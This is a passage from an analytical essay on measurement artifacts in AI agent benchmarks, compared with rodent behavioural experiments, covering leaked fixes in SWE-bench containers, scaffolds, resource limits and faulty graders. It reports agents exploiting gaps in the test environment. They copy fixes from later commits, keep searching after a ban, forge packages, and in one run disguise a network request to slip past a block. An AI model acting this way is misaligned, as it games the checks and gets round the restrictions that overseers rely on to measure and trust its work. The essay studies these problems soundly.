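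The figure for Opus 4.6 is odd because Cursor blocked access to the web as well as the history and still found a drop of less than one point. The two groups used different scaffolds, and the one Gupta and colleagues used urges Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls. This may have led Opus to read more of the history, although they did not test that explanation. Instructions can have this effect. Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.40% in the leaky containers with its usual instructions and 66.81% when told to read a file's history before editing it. With the later commits removed, it scored 49.68%. Jain also saw more lookups after telling a model to keep working without stopping.

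Opus 4.8 varied even more. Cursor's auditor found that it looked up fixes on the web in more than half of its runs, but in Gui's sealed containers it made no attempt to find one. Its only flagged commands there were checks of installed packages, in a task that called for them. A tester who measures how much a model gains from a leak therefore can't assume that the figure will hold under other instructions.

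According to Jain, SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later commits from the environments they distribute and did further clean-up in early 2026, but Cursor had downloaded its copies before the repair. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the clean-up code they were using covered only Python projects, so the fixes were still present in the projects in SWE-bench Multilingual's other languages. After Zheng and colleagues removed them, none of eight models scored higher, and Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points.

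SWE-bench Pro had the same fault, although OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it as a replacement for the contaminated Verified set. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a fix that moves the history to a hidden folder and blocks five GitHub addresses. Deleting the history would be safer, since some models in Gui's study searched the whole disk.

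Dan and colleagues went further and blocked all network traffic except to the model. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model, but the network blocked it. Other agents forged packages that they could not download, so the researchers also had to grade each solution in a fresh container. Under these conditions, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues had repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, so this score is not comparable with Cursor's 73.0%. The score does show that the strongest models no longer need to look up fixes to do well on this test, though they may still remember some of them.

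### The program that was too new

In one of Cursor's cases, the first clue came from a program installed in the container, not from the history or the web. The task was based on a 2019 bug report about jq, a small program for handling data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq and failed, because the container was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that a fix existed and went looking for it.

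The installed program did not contain the answer in readable form. An agent could learn from it only that there was an answer to find and probably also that the task was old, which matters for whether models can tell they are being tested. Neither of Cursor's two measures would remove this clue, so the tester would have to install a version of jq from before the fix.

Shepard had to swap pieces of floor to learn what his rats were relying on. Cursor could read the agent's commands and stated reasoning, but someone still had to notice that the version of an installed program mattered.

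### How a leak can reverse a ranking

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 (max) 79.15 to 76.33 in the open setup but lost 71.60 to 76.06 in the closed setup. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists, Composer drops from ninth place in the open setup to last in the closed one.

The leak did not cancel out of the comparison, because Composer gained 7.55 points from the open setup and Opus 4.6 only 0.27. Ignoring chance variation, the terms introduced earlier give

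open: +2.82 = −0.82 + 3.64

closed: −4.46 = −0.82 − 3.64

Here −0.82 is the average difference between the models across the two setups, and 3.64 is the interaction. Half of that average comes from the leaky setup, so it is no better an estimate of skill than the comparison within either setup. A tester who wants to know which model is better at fixing bugs unaided should use the scores from the closed setup.

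Chance variation is a real concern with gaps this small. A single run through 300 tasks has a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 300) ≈ 2.5 points

so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Repeated runs, and the fact that both models did the same tasks, would make it smaller, but Jain gives no margins of error. On these numbers alone, the reversal could partly be luck.

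Gupta and colleagues' results contain a clearer example of a leak changing which model scores higher. In SWE-bench Pro containers that leaked later commits, Qwen3-Coder Next beat Opus 4.5 by 57.75 to 54.58. After the researchers deleted those commits, Qwen3-Coder Next lost by 43.39 to 53.70. The gap between the models shifted by more than 13 points, while each score from the leaky containers has a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

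Leaks can distort comparisons over time in the same way. OpenAI reports that the best scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If newer models are better at finding leaked fixes, as Jain argues, part of that rise does not reflect better programming. But newer models do not always look for leaked fixes more often than older ones. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, only 32 of 642 runs by Opus 5 contacted a code-hosting site.

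### What the drop in score measures

Blocking internet access also removes legitimate help, such as documentation. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) concedes that some bug reports contain links or images that an agent can't open without the web. Cursor's setup also removed the project's earlier history, which a developer would normally have. Some of the drop may therefore come from making the task harder.

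Ludwig and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Multilingual with the network open and closed, and with two sets of instructions. The default set did not mention looking up solutions. The other set told the agent to work out its own solution from the code provided. The project histories were clean throughout.

| Model | Default, open | Default, closed | Own solution, open | Own solution, closed |
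|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

Closing the network lowered scores by 9.4 to 12.7 points when agents had the default instructions. When they were told to work independently, it hardly lowered scores at all, and one model even improved. If the agents had been getting much legitimate help from the web, scores should have dropped in both cases.

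A weakness of the argument is that the second set of instructions confined agents to the code they had been given, so they may have stopped reading documentation as well as fixes. If so, closing the network could not have removed any help they were still using.

The same study helps estimate how much of the drop came from losing legitimate help, such as documentation. Ludwig and colleagues also ran DeepSWE, a set of 113 original tasks with far fewer answers for an agent to retrieve, using the default instructions. Closing the network lowered scores there by only 1.5 to 4.4 points. Lost documentation doesn't explain all of that decrease, because the panel found that in 3.2% to 7.7% of the open-network runs, the agent used a successful exploit and then passed the task. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Multilingual, and drops this small could be due to chance. Still, legitimate help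 probably explains only a minor part of the 9 to 13 points lost on SWE-bench Multilingual.

Another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocked code-hosting sites but not the rest of the web, so most documentation would still have been accessible. Dan and colleagues report that one model then failed 186 tasks it had previously passed, and passed 15 it had previously failed.

The drop can also understate how many answers a model remembered or retrieved. A model that remembers a fix can still produce it after the tester closes the network. Cursor also left package sites open, which distribute both old and corrected versions of programs. o3 had used such a site to get around SWE-bench Verified, so Cursor's closed scores may still include some retrieved answers.

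### Is looking up a fix cheating?

CAISI objects to agents looking up answers because this could not happen in the situation the test is supposed to represent. A developer facing a new bug can't read a fix that won't be written until next month, so a score that depends on reading it will not predict how the agent performs at work. Hamin and Edelman therefore define cheating by its effect on the measurement in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. An agent cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester built it, whatever the agent may have "intended".

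But professional programmers look things up all the time. If a user reports a bug that the developers have already fixed in a newer version, copying that fix is usually best, because it is quicker than writing a new one and other people have tested it. Gui accepts that developers often carry a fix from a newer version of a program back to an older one. Trying the bug on a newer release, as the agent did with jq, is also good practice. Jain agrees that broad access can be a proper part of a test that measures how well an agent uses everything available to it.

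Both sides are right, but about different things a test could measure. A copied fix is no evidence either way about whether a model can work out a repair, just as the listening mouse's score was no evidence about its sense of smell. But finding the fix is a success if the test is meant to measure whether an agent can get a bug fixed by any available means.

Even for the broader construct, an open SWE-bench score is misleading, because every bug in the test has a published fix and most bugs that people give to agents presumably do not. Suppose that a share *q* of a company's bugs have published fixes, and that the open and closed scores apply to the two kinds of bug:

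expected score = q × open score + (1 − q) × closed score

With a *q* of 10%, Opus 4.8 would fix about 74% of the company's bugs rather than 87%, and Composer 2.5 would fix about 56% rather than 75%. The closed score is a much better guide unless published fixes are common.

The word "cheating" also suggests that the agent broke a rule, but often there was no rule. Ludwig and colleagues' default instructions neither allowed nor forbade lookups, and agents attempted some shortcut in 61% to 90% of runs with the network open. After the researchers forbade it, the figure fell to between 10% and 14%. Most of the original lookups were therefore not defiance, though the attempts that continued despite the ban are harder to excuse.

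Researchers also disagree about what counts as cheating. Gui counts a fix recalled from training as honest work, while Ludwig and colleagues count code written from such memories as an exploit. Gui also treats reading the full project history as normal engineering. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* describes a stricter policy, in which researchers who could not disable the history commands failed any otherwise successful run that had used one. This penalises an agent for reading old commits that any developer could see.

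The bluemonday agent may have been in that position. The bug was a regression, a break in something that had once worked, and the agent's closing message referred to "the fix pattern used before". If the commit it copied was older than the bug, a human maintainer could also have found and copied it.

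## Getting used to the apparatus

Unfamiliar equipment usually lowers a score, whereas leaked answers usually raise it. An animal may be too frightened to use the equipment or may not know how it works, so experimenters let animals get used to the apparatus before scoring them. *Habituation* is the fading of a subject's reaction to a new place, object or noise with repeated exposure. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, add that a decline caused by tired senses or muscles does not count as habituation, and that habituation can be specific to the place where it happened. For example, a mouse that has stopped reacting to a pump in one cage may react to the same pump in another.

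### What a first session measures

An animal may score low in its first session because it lacks the ability being tested. It may also score low because it is afraid of the new surroundings, or because it has not worked out that a spout gives water or that a touch on the screen counts as an answer.

Fear can completely hide an ability. Genzel points out that rodents will not eat in an unfamiliar place, so a hungry rat may not search for food even if it remembers where the food is, and a mouse that hugs the wall of a water maze may be frightened rather than forgetful. Learning the equipment can also take up most of an experiment. In a project Genzel describes, seven laboratories trained mice on the same decision task. Training took from 3 to 59 days, but the trained mice then performed very similarly in all seven laboratories. Comparing the mice after ten days would mostly have measured how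 fast they were learning the procedure.

In the novel object test, fear of new things can hide memory when scores are averaged. A mouse explores two objects, and the experimenter later swaps one for a new object. A mouse that remembers the old object usually spends more time on the new one, but some mice avoid new things. Suppose five mice spend 20 of 30 seconds on the new object and five others spend 10. The average is 15 seconds, the same as for mice with no memory of the old object, although all ten could tell the objects apart. Genzel therefore recommends looking for clusters among the individual scores.

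Laboratories deal with the problem by making everything familiar except the object. In *PGC-1α regulates critical period onset/closure, mediating cortical plasticity*, the mice first spent ten minutes in the empty arena. *Comparison of Neurological Function in Males and Females from Two Substrains* describes a more thorough protocol, in which the mice had two days in the arena and then two days with practice objects that looked nothing like the test objects. This got them used to meeting new objects without making the test objects familiar.

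### When familiarity spoils a test

Some tests work only on animals that haven't taken them before. The elevated plus maze is a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones, and testers treat more time in the open arms as a sign of lower anxiety. Tucker and McCabe (2017), in *Behavior of Male and Female C57BL/6J Mice Is More Consistent*, put mice in the maze five times. The mice spent about 22% of the first session in the open arms and about 7% of the fifth. Waiting a week between sessions instead of a day made little difference.

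A control group can correct for a general decline like this one, but not for a drug losing its effect when the test is repeated. Tucker and McCabe cite earlier work in which anti-anxiety drugs no longer increased open-arm time once an animal had already been in the maze. A second session could therefore make an effective drug look ineffective. In rats, a gap of 28 days between sessions brings behaviour back to its starting level, but in one experiment the drug still had its effect only when the researchers also moved the second session to another room. This fits the finding that habituation can be tied to a place.

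The effect of repeated testing also depends on the maze's design. In a ring-shaped version with alternating open and walled quarters, mice tested daily reduced their time in the open quarters only from about 40% to 33% over five sessions.

Experience with other equipment can have similar effects. *Effects of test experience, closed-arm wall color, and illumination level* reports that mice explored the open arms less if they had already been through certain other tests. Saré, Lemons and Smith (2021), in *Behavior Testing in Rodents*, report that mice that had taken a series of tests were less active in an open arena than inexperienced mice, but better at balancing on a rotating rod. Since experience lowers some scores and raises others, no single correction will work for all of them. Some reactions also don't fade with repetition. For example, mice became just as agitated by a change of cage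 however often it happened.

### The mice that stayed away from the water

In an automated cage, the machine that delivers the reward may also frighten the animal. In *Two-dimensional reward evaluation in mice*, Nachev, Rivalan and Winter (2021) studied how mice choose between water dispensers that differ in how much they give and how often. The mice lived together in a cage where a motor-driven syringe pump supplied four dispensers. Nachev and colleagues tested three cohorts one after another, starting with ten female mice in each and aiming to finish with eight.

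In the first phase, which was meant to be easy, every nose poke at any dispenser brought 20 microlitres of water. A mouse moved on to training once it had drunk more than a millilitre in one 18-hour session, which took just over 50 pokes. In the third cohort, only six of the ten mice had moved on after two days. The other four had made unusually few visits, and Nachev and colleagues suspected that the pump's noise was scaring shy mice away.

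The researchers added a phase in which the dispensers gave 7 microlitres every minute, whatever the mice did. The noise now came regularly instead of starting when a mouse put its nose in. After two days, every mouse had made at least 200 nose pokes. Two days later, all ten had completed training, and the researchers removed two at random to bring the group to eight. They have since made noise habituation the standard first step.

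The four slow mice could evidently learn the procedure, and dropping them would have left a sample of bolder animals. The evidence that noise was the obstacle is weaker, because the new phase also gave the mice free water at the spouts and two more days in the cage, and there was no control group. The first cohort had lived in the same loud cage, and at least eight of its mice got through without the extra phase. To isolate the effect of the noise, an experimenter could run the pump without water for one group, deliver water silently to a second, and give a third group only the extra time in the cage.

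### The cage with the quieter pump

Nachev and colleagues had kept the second cohort in a nearly identical cage with a different pump, which was barely audible to a person. These mice made different choices.

In one condition, mice could choose between a dispenser that gave 4 microlitres on half of visits and one that gave 20 microlitres on a fifth of visits. The larger reward averaged 4 microlitres a visit, against 2 for the smaller. Mice in the loud cage tended to prefer the larger reward, while mice in the quiet cage preferred the more reliable dispenser. In a second experiment, the small reward came every time, so both dispensers averaged 4 microlitres a visit. The two cohorts from the loud cage chose the larger reward 48% of the time. Across all 24 mice the figure was 41%, which implies about 27% for the quiet-cage mice.

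Because of this difference, a laboratory with only the quiet cage would have reached a different conclusion about how mice decide than one with only the loud cage. Nachev and colleagues compared the mice's choices with six possible decision rules. For the quiet cage, the best fit in all four experiments was a rule that compares probabilities first and volumes second, and the reverse rule, "volume first", fitted worst. For the loud cage, rules that combine both kinds of information fitted best at first, but "volume first" fitted best in the last two experiments.

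Nachev and colleagues suspect that the sound of the pump caused the difference. In the loud cage, a mouse could hear whether water was coming and leave at once if it was not. In the quiet cage it had to wait to find out, so an unrewarded visit took longer and a reliable dispenser became more attractive. Consistent with this hypothesis, the quiet-cage mice stayed longer on unrewarded visits, and the loud-cage mice shortened theirs over the weeks as they became better at telling volumes of water apart.

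The hypothesis still needs a direct test. The pumps also differed in precision, although Nachev and colleagues doubt that this was enough to explain the differences in choice. In a separate experiment they moved two cohorts from one cage to the other, and the differences depended mainly on the cage, not the cohort. This makes it unlikely that the second cohort was unusual, but it doesn't identify which feature of the cage was responsible. Playing a recording of the loud pump in the quiet cage on rewarded visits would test whether it was the sound.

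This sound came after the mouse had chosen a dispenser, so it didn't give away the answer as the sounds from Shepard's floor did. Habituation would not have removed its influence, because a mouse that no longer fears a pump can still learn from its noise, and the habituation phase paired that noise with water.

### What could correspond to habituation in a model

A language model normally starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so practice runs will not make it more familiar with the equipment unless somebody saves notes from them or uses them for training. A model can have trouble with the equipment even if it does not fear novelty, and three things can reduce that trouble.

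Training is the closest equivalent to lasting habituation for AI models. Developers train models to use particular tools and reply in particular formats, and the effect carries over into every later run. But this training happens before the test, and the tester may not know which tools the developer used.

A model can also adapt within a run if the scaffold keeps the results of its earlier steps available, but the adaptation does not last beyond that run.

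The third is *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show the ability it has by choosing suitable instructions, tools and budget. This changes the apparatus and leaves the model as it is. Animal testers do something similar when they change how they handle a mouse. Saré and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to tell two urine samples apart. Mice moved in a plastic tube did well, while mice picked up by the tail never explored the samples. A tester who knew only the second result might have concluded that mice cannot tell the samples apart.

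An unfamiliar interface can hide a model's ability in the same way. If a model has learned to edit files with one tool and the test requires another, some of its failures will be editing mistakes that the grader counts as bad programming. Training a model on the test's interface causes the opposite error. The model wastes fewer steps, and its score rises even if it is no better at the same work elsewhere. To detect this, a tester can present the same tasks through a second interface of similar quality. If the model leads other models by 12 points on the original interface but by 3 on the second, much of the lead came from familiarity with the original.

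Elicitation can also go too far. If the tester writes a strategy for the task into the instructions, the score partly measures the tester's insight.

### Nine rodent tests for language models

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) evaluates 13 language models on text versions of nine rodent tests, including the water maze, an eight-arm maze, and a shuttle box, in which the subject must cross to the other side after a signal to avoid a penalty. The model sees a map drawn in keyboard characters and can move forward, turn left, turn right, or stay put. The instructions are the same for all nine tests. They explain the moves and give general advice, such as keeping track of position, but do not reveal the goal.

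By default, the model sees its last five observations and actions and chooses up to eight moves at a time. It can also write itself a note of up to 500 characters. The note and those five steps are its only record of what it has found in a maze.

| Subject | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| Rodents (approximate) | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model | 68.0% |
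| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |

Bugaud estimated the animal figures from published learning curves, converting measures such as path length into a pass or fail, and did not run rodents in these mazes. The figures describe animals after several training sessions, whereas each task was new to the models, so the comparison favours the animals in this respect.

Other features favour the models. The water maze's "hidden" platform appears on the map as a symbol, and a simple search program that looks for goal symbols finds it every time. Bugaud also presented each test in three views and counted only each model's best one. The leading commercial models had only ten trials per view, and with so few, a model with a true success rate of 50% in all three views would average about 63% on its best by luck alone. According to Bugaud, using only the overhead view lowers scores by roughly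 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, which could be above or below the rodents.

Bugaud then varied the interface for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It succeeded in 57.0% of trials when shown one past step and 26.7% when shown ten. It scored 51.9% when it made four moves at a time and 20.0% when it made sixteen. Instructions to reason step by step lowered its score from 46.7% to 31.9%. Bugaud concludes that CheeseBench measures a model together with its interface.

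The conclusion is sound, but the range from 20% to 57% probably exaggerates the effect. The default settings appear in all three comparisons, and the model scored 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7% with them. Each figure rests on 135 trials, so its standard error is at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 135) ≈ 4.3 points

and the standard error of a difference between two such figures is at most 6.1. A gap of 15.6 points between identical settings is more than chance would usually produce, so something else may have varied between the runs.

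Some differences between models are too large to blame on this noise. In the eight-armed maze, which requires the subject to remember where it has been, no open-weight model got above 10%, but Opus 4.7 scored 100% with the same kind of note and the same five steps. In the shuttle box the order was reversed. One Qwen model reached 95%, while most commercial models scored only 10% to 40%. Bugaud suggests the commercial models were slower to act while the rewards were still unclear, but has not tested this.

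### ARC-AGI-3 and what the model may remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on a level with the median for people who completed it. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

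In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the official test. It found two causes in the scaffold. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise a long conversation instead of cutting it. When it let GPT-5.6 Sol do both, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

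ARC Prize replied that it gives every model the same setup, without provider-specific features, so that the comparison is fair. According to The Decoder, the two sides disagree over whether that setup was neutral or relied on an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface had.

ARC Prize now reports scores from two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter. Its standard score depended heavily on the effort setting and fell as low as 17.5%. With the adapter, it never scored below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set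 to "none".

The novel object test, which needs a new object in a familiar arena, helps to explain the disagreement. ARC-AGI-3 needs new games, and OpenAI in effect argues that the way a model keeps its memory is part of the arena. On this view, the adapter removes an obstacle that has nothing to do with learning games. It also makes the comparison with people fairer, since human players do not lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize wants to test a broader ability. It believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which would make coping with a bare interface part of that ability.

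### Which of the scores can be compared

Newer models were out by November 2026. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100%, and Faisal (2026) adds in *ARC Prize 2026* that it used a provider adapter to do so. For the standard scores, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% for Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

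| Model | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (best scores) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | not given |

Changing the setup changed Astra's score by about 30 points. Astra scored 100% in the other setup, so the points it missed in the standard one were not due to an inability to solve the games.

Fable's 79% can be compared with Astra's 70.3%, because both come from the standard setup. Fable did better there by 8.7 points, which is a useful result for anyone who plans to run both models through a similarly bare interface. It is weaker evidence that Fable is better at learning new games in general. In the terms introduced earlier,

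8.7 = (S_Fable − S_Astra) + (I_Fable − I_Astra) + chance

and if losing its hidden reasoning hurts Astra more than Fable, part of the gap is interaction, and another scaffold might rank the two differently.

Comparing Fable's 79% with Astra's 100% doesn't show which model is better, because both the model and the setup differ. Fable could probably also score higher than it did on the standard setup. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, scored 99.95% with Strands's scaffold and 30.16% on the standard setup. This comparison changes the whole scaffold rather than two memory settings, but it shows that the standard setup lowers scores for more than just OpenAI's models.

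Running Fable with its own provider's memory features would give a second fair comparison, but perhaps not a very informative one, because Astra has already reached the maximum score and Fable could at best tie. The same ceiling hides progress between versions of Astra. The standard score rose by 7.6 points from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, while the adapter score could rise by only 0.1.

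## Equipment faults, resource limits and chance variation

A mouse that cannot walk will do badly on a memory test that requires walking, however good its memory is. In *Rigor and reproducibility in rodent behavioral research*, Gulinello, Mitchell and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to check an animal's general health before anything more complex. An AI agent can also fail because something stops it from working, such as the computer running out of memory, or it can do the work properly and still get a failing grade. Either result becomes an apparatus artifact if the tester blames the model. Luck is random error, not an artifact, but a lucky run can also put the wrong model in first place.

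### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 2026 experiment that began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container faults, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

The problem came from how Anthropic enforced the limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The software that runs a container has one setting for the amount it reserves and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run that might have succeeded. The leaderboard used a provider that let containers exceed the limit temporarily.

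Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Gain in success rate over the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that | 2.1% | about 2 points (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points (p < 0.01) |

At first, raising a resource limit prevents spurious crashes. Raising it further makes the tasks easier, because an agent can then use methods that the limit had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. Consistent with this, errors fell by 1.6 points between the triple limit and no limit, while successes rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a pass, more than half of the gain must have come from runs that would otherwise have failed without crashing.

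Whether the change happens at three times the recommended amount is less certain. A 2-point gain with a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true gain from tripling the limit could be anywhere from about −2.7 to +6.7 points. Anthropic says most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, but these scores are too imprecise to confirm or refute that. If the later gain of almost 4 points has a similar standard error, it could also be partly luck.

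The bn-fit-modify task shows the mechanism more clearly. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any solution code. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. The limit can therefore change how the models rank. A company that plans to run agents on small computers may want to keep a tight limit, but a tester who wants to measure statistical skill should relax it.

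The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. In *AgenticDataBench* (2026), rerunning failed data-analysis tasks with more steps and time did not significantly improve scores and mostly prolonged unproductive loops. But fewer than 0.6% of tasks had reached the overall limits, so there was little to gain from raising them.

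Anthropic recommends setting the kill limit above the reserved amount, but close enough to it that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. The Terminal-Bench team used this method to set the resources for version 4.0. It also gave every task eight hours, and the leading models now rarely run out of time.

### What to do with a run that crashed

Crashes are common enough that the rule for handling them matters. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), about 27% of the Terminal-Bench trials collected for one analysis ended in infrastructure failures, such as crashed containers, login errors and interruptions at the model provider. The researchers removed these trials but kept the ones that ran out of time, and graded whatever the agent had left behind. Of the timed-out trials, 11.8% passed.

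A tester can count a crashed run as a failure, leave it out or repeat it. Counting it as a failure blames the model for an equipment fault. Leaving it out is fair only if crashes are equally likely on easy and hard tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. Suppose a model passes 334 of the 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would pass.

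Repeating the run is usually best, and Epoch AI normally repeats runs until no errors remain before it publishes a score. But if the agent caused the crash itself, for example by filling the memory, a repeat gives it a second chance that other failed runs do not get.

Faults can also occur outside the tester's own computers, because many testers reach a model over the internet through a company that hosts it. When Epoch AI ran the same models through several hosts, some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers short or allowed less text than they advertised. Epoch AI deliberately scored errors as failures in this experiment, and every model's score differed between hosts. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of repairing faulty computer systems, more than a third of the failures by the model Muse Spark 1.3 were runs in which the agent never declared that it had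 finished, which the paper attributes to the model's provider.

A benchmark can also develop faults after its release. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine of them depended on outside software that had changed since the team built the benchmark, and eight had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Some of the others had instructions that did not match their tests. In one task, the instructions specified a database query in PostgreSQL, but the tests required the dialect of another program, Spark. Most of the agents the team compared scored higher after the repairs, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points.

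### Graders that reject good work or accept bad work

OpenAI audited two programming benchmarks and found many faults of this last kind. In February 2026 it reported on 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the task description. For example, one task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests check for three because the developers had fixed all three in one change.

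These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the full 500, and the unaudited tasks may include more.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways.

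In one review, AI agents investigated each project several times by inspecting its code and running its tests, and a researcher then made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers assessed each flagged task, and 249 tasks were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

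| Defect | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They demand one particular way of writing the solution | Lowers them |
| Underspecified instructions | They omit something that the hidden tests require | Lowers them |
| Misleading instructions | They point toward behaviour that the tests reject | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | They check only part of the feature, so an incomplete solution passes | Raises them |

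The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose misleading instructions asked for one space when the hidden test required two.

The two reviews were not fully independent. Both covered only the flagged tasks, and the engineers could read the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. The filter also drew on records of failed attempts, which help identify tests that reject correct work but are of little use for finding tests that accept incorrect work. The share of overly lenient tests is therefore especially uncertain. The agent review identified low coverage as the problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers did so in 9.4%.

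*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude, in which lenient tests were the most common fault. One task requires a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but all of its tests supply an address. Another task has tests that only a wrong solution can pass, because the original developers made a mistake that they corrected later.

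Different methods of auditing find different faults. When Dan and colleagues prepared their revised version of the benchmark, a comparison of instructions with tests flagged 161 tasks, while an analysis of failed runs flagged 54. Only 15 tasks were on both lists. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) requires stronger proof of a fault. An AI agent has to write an alternative fix that follows the instructions, and the task's tests have to reject it. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection for training agents, had tests that were too strict. Models still had to judge whether each alternative fix was valid, and for 128 of the tasks only one of the two model families confirmed the verdict.

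Models can sometimes pass a broken task. In the agent review, about 23% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks had defects that usually lower scores (27.4 minus 4.1). If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 77%, but the best model had reached 80.3%. Some models must have met requirements that the instructions left out or contradicted. They may have guessed the requirements from nearby code, remembered them from training or copied a leaked fix, which would contain the exact names the tests require.

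OpenAI has direct evidence that memory can help a model pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from later release notes. Strict tests therefore penalise a model that works from the description more than one that remembers the original fix.

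### The same agent, run again

An agent's score changes from run to run even when the equipment is sound and the grader is fair. To measure this variation, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models, each with two scaffolds and two randomness settings. They ran every combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 single-task runs. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

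Those ranges tend to widen with more repeats, because more repeats produce more extreme scores. The standard deviation, which does not have this problem, ran from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

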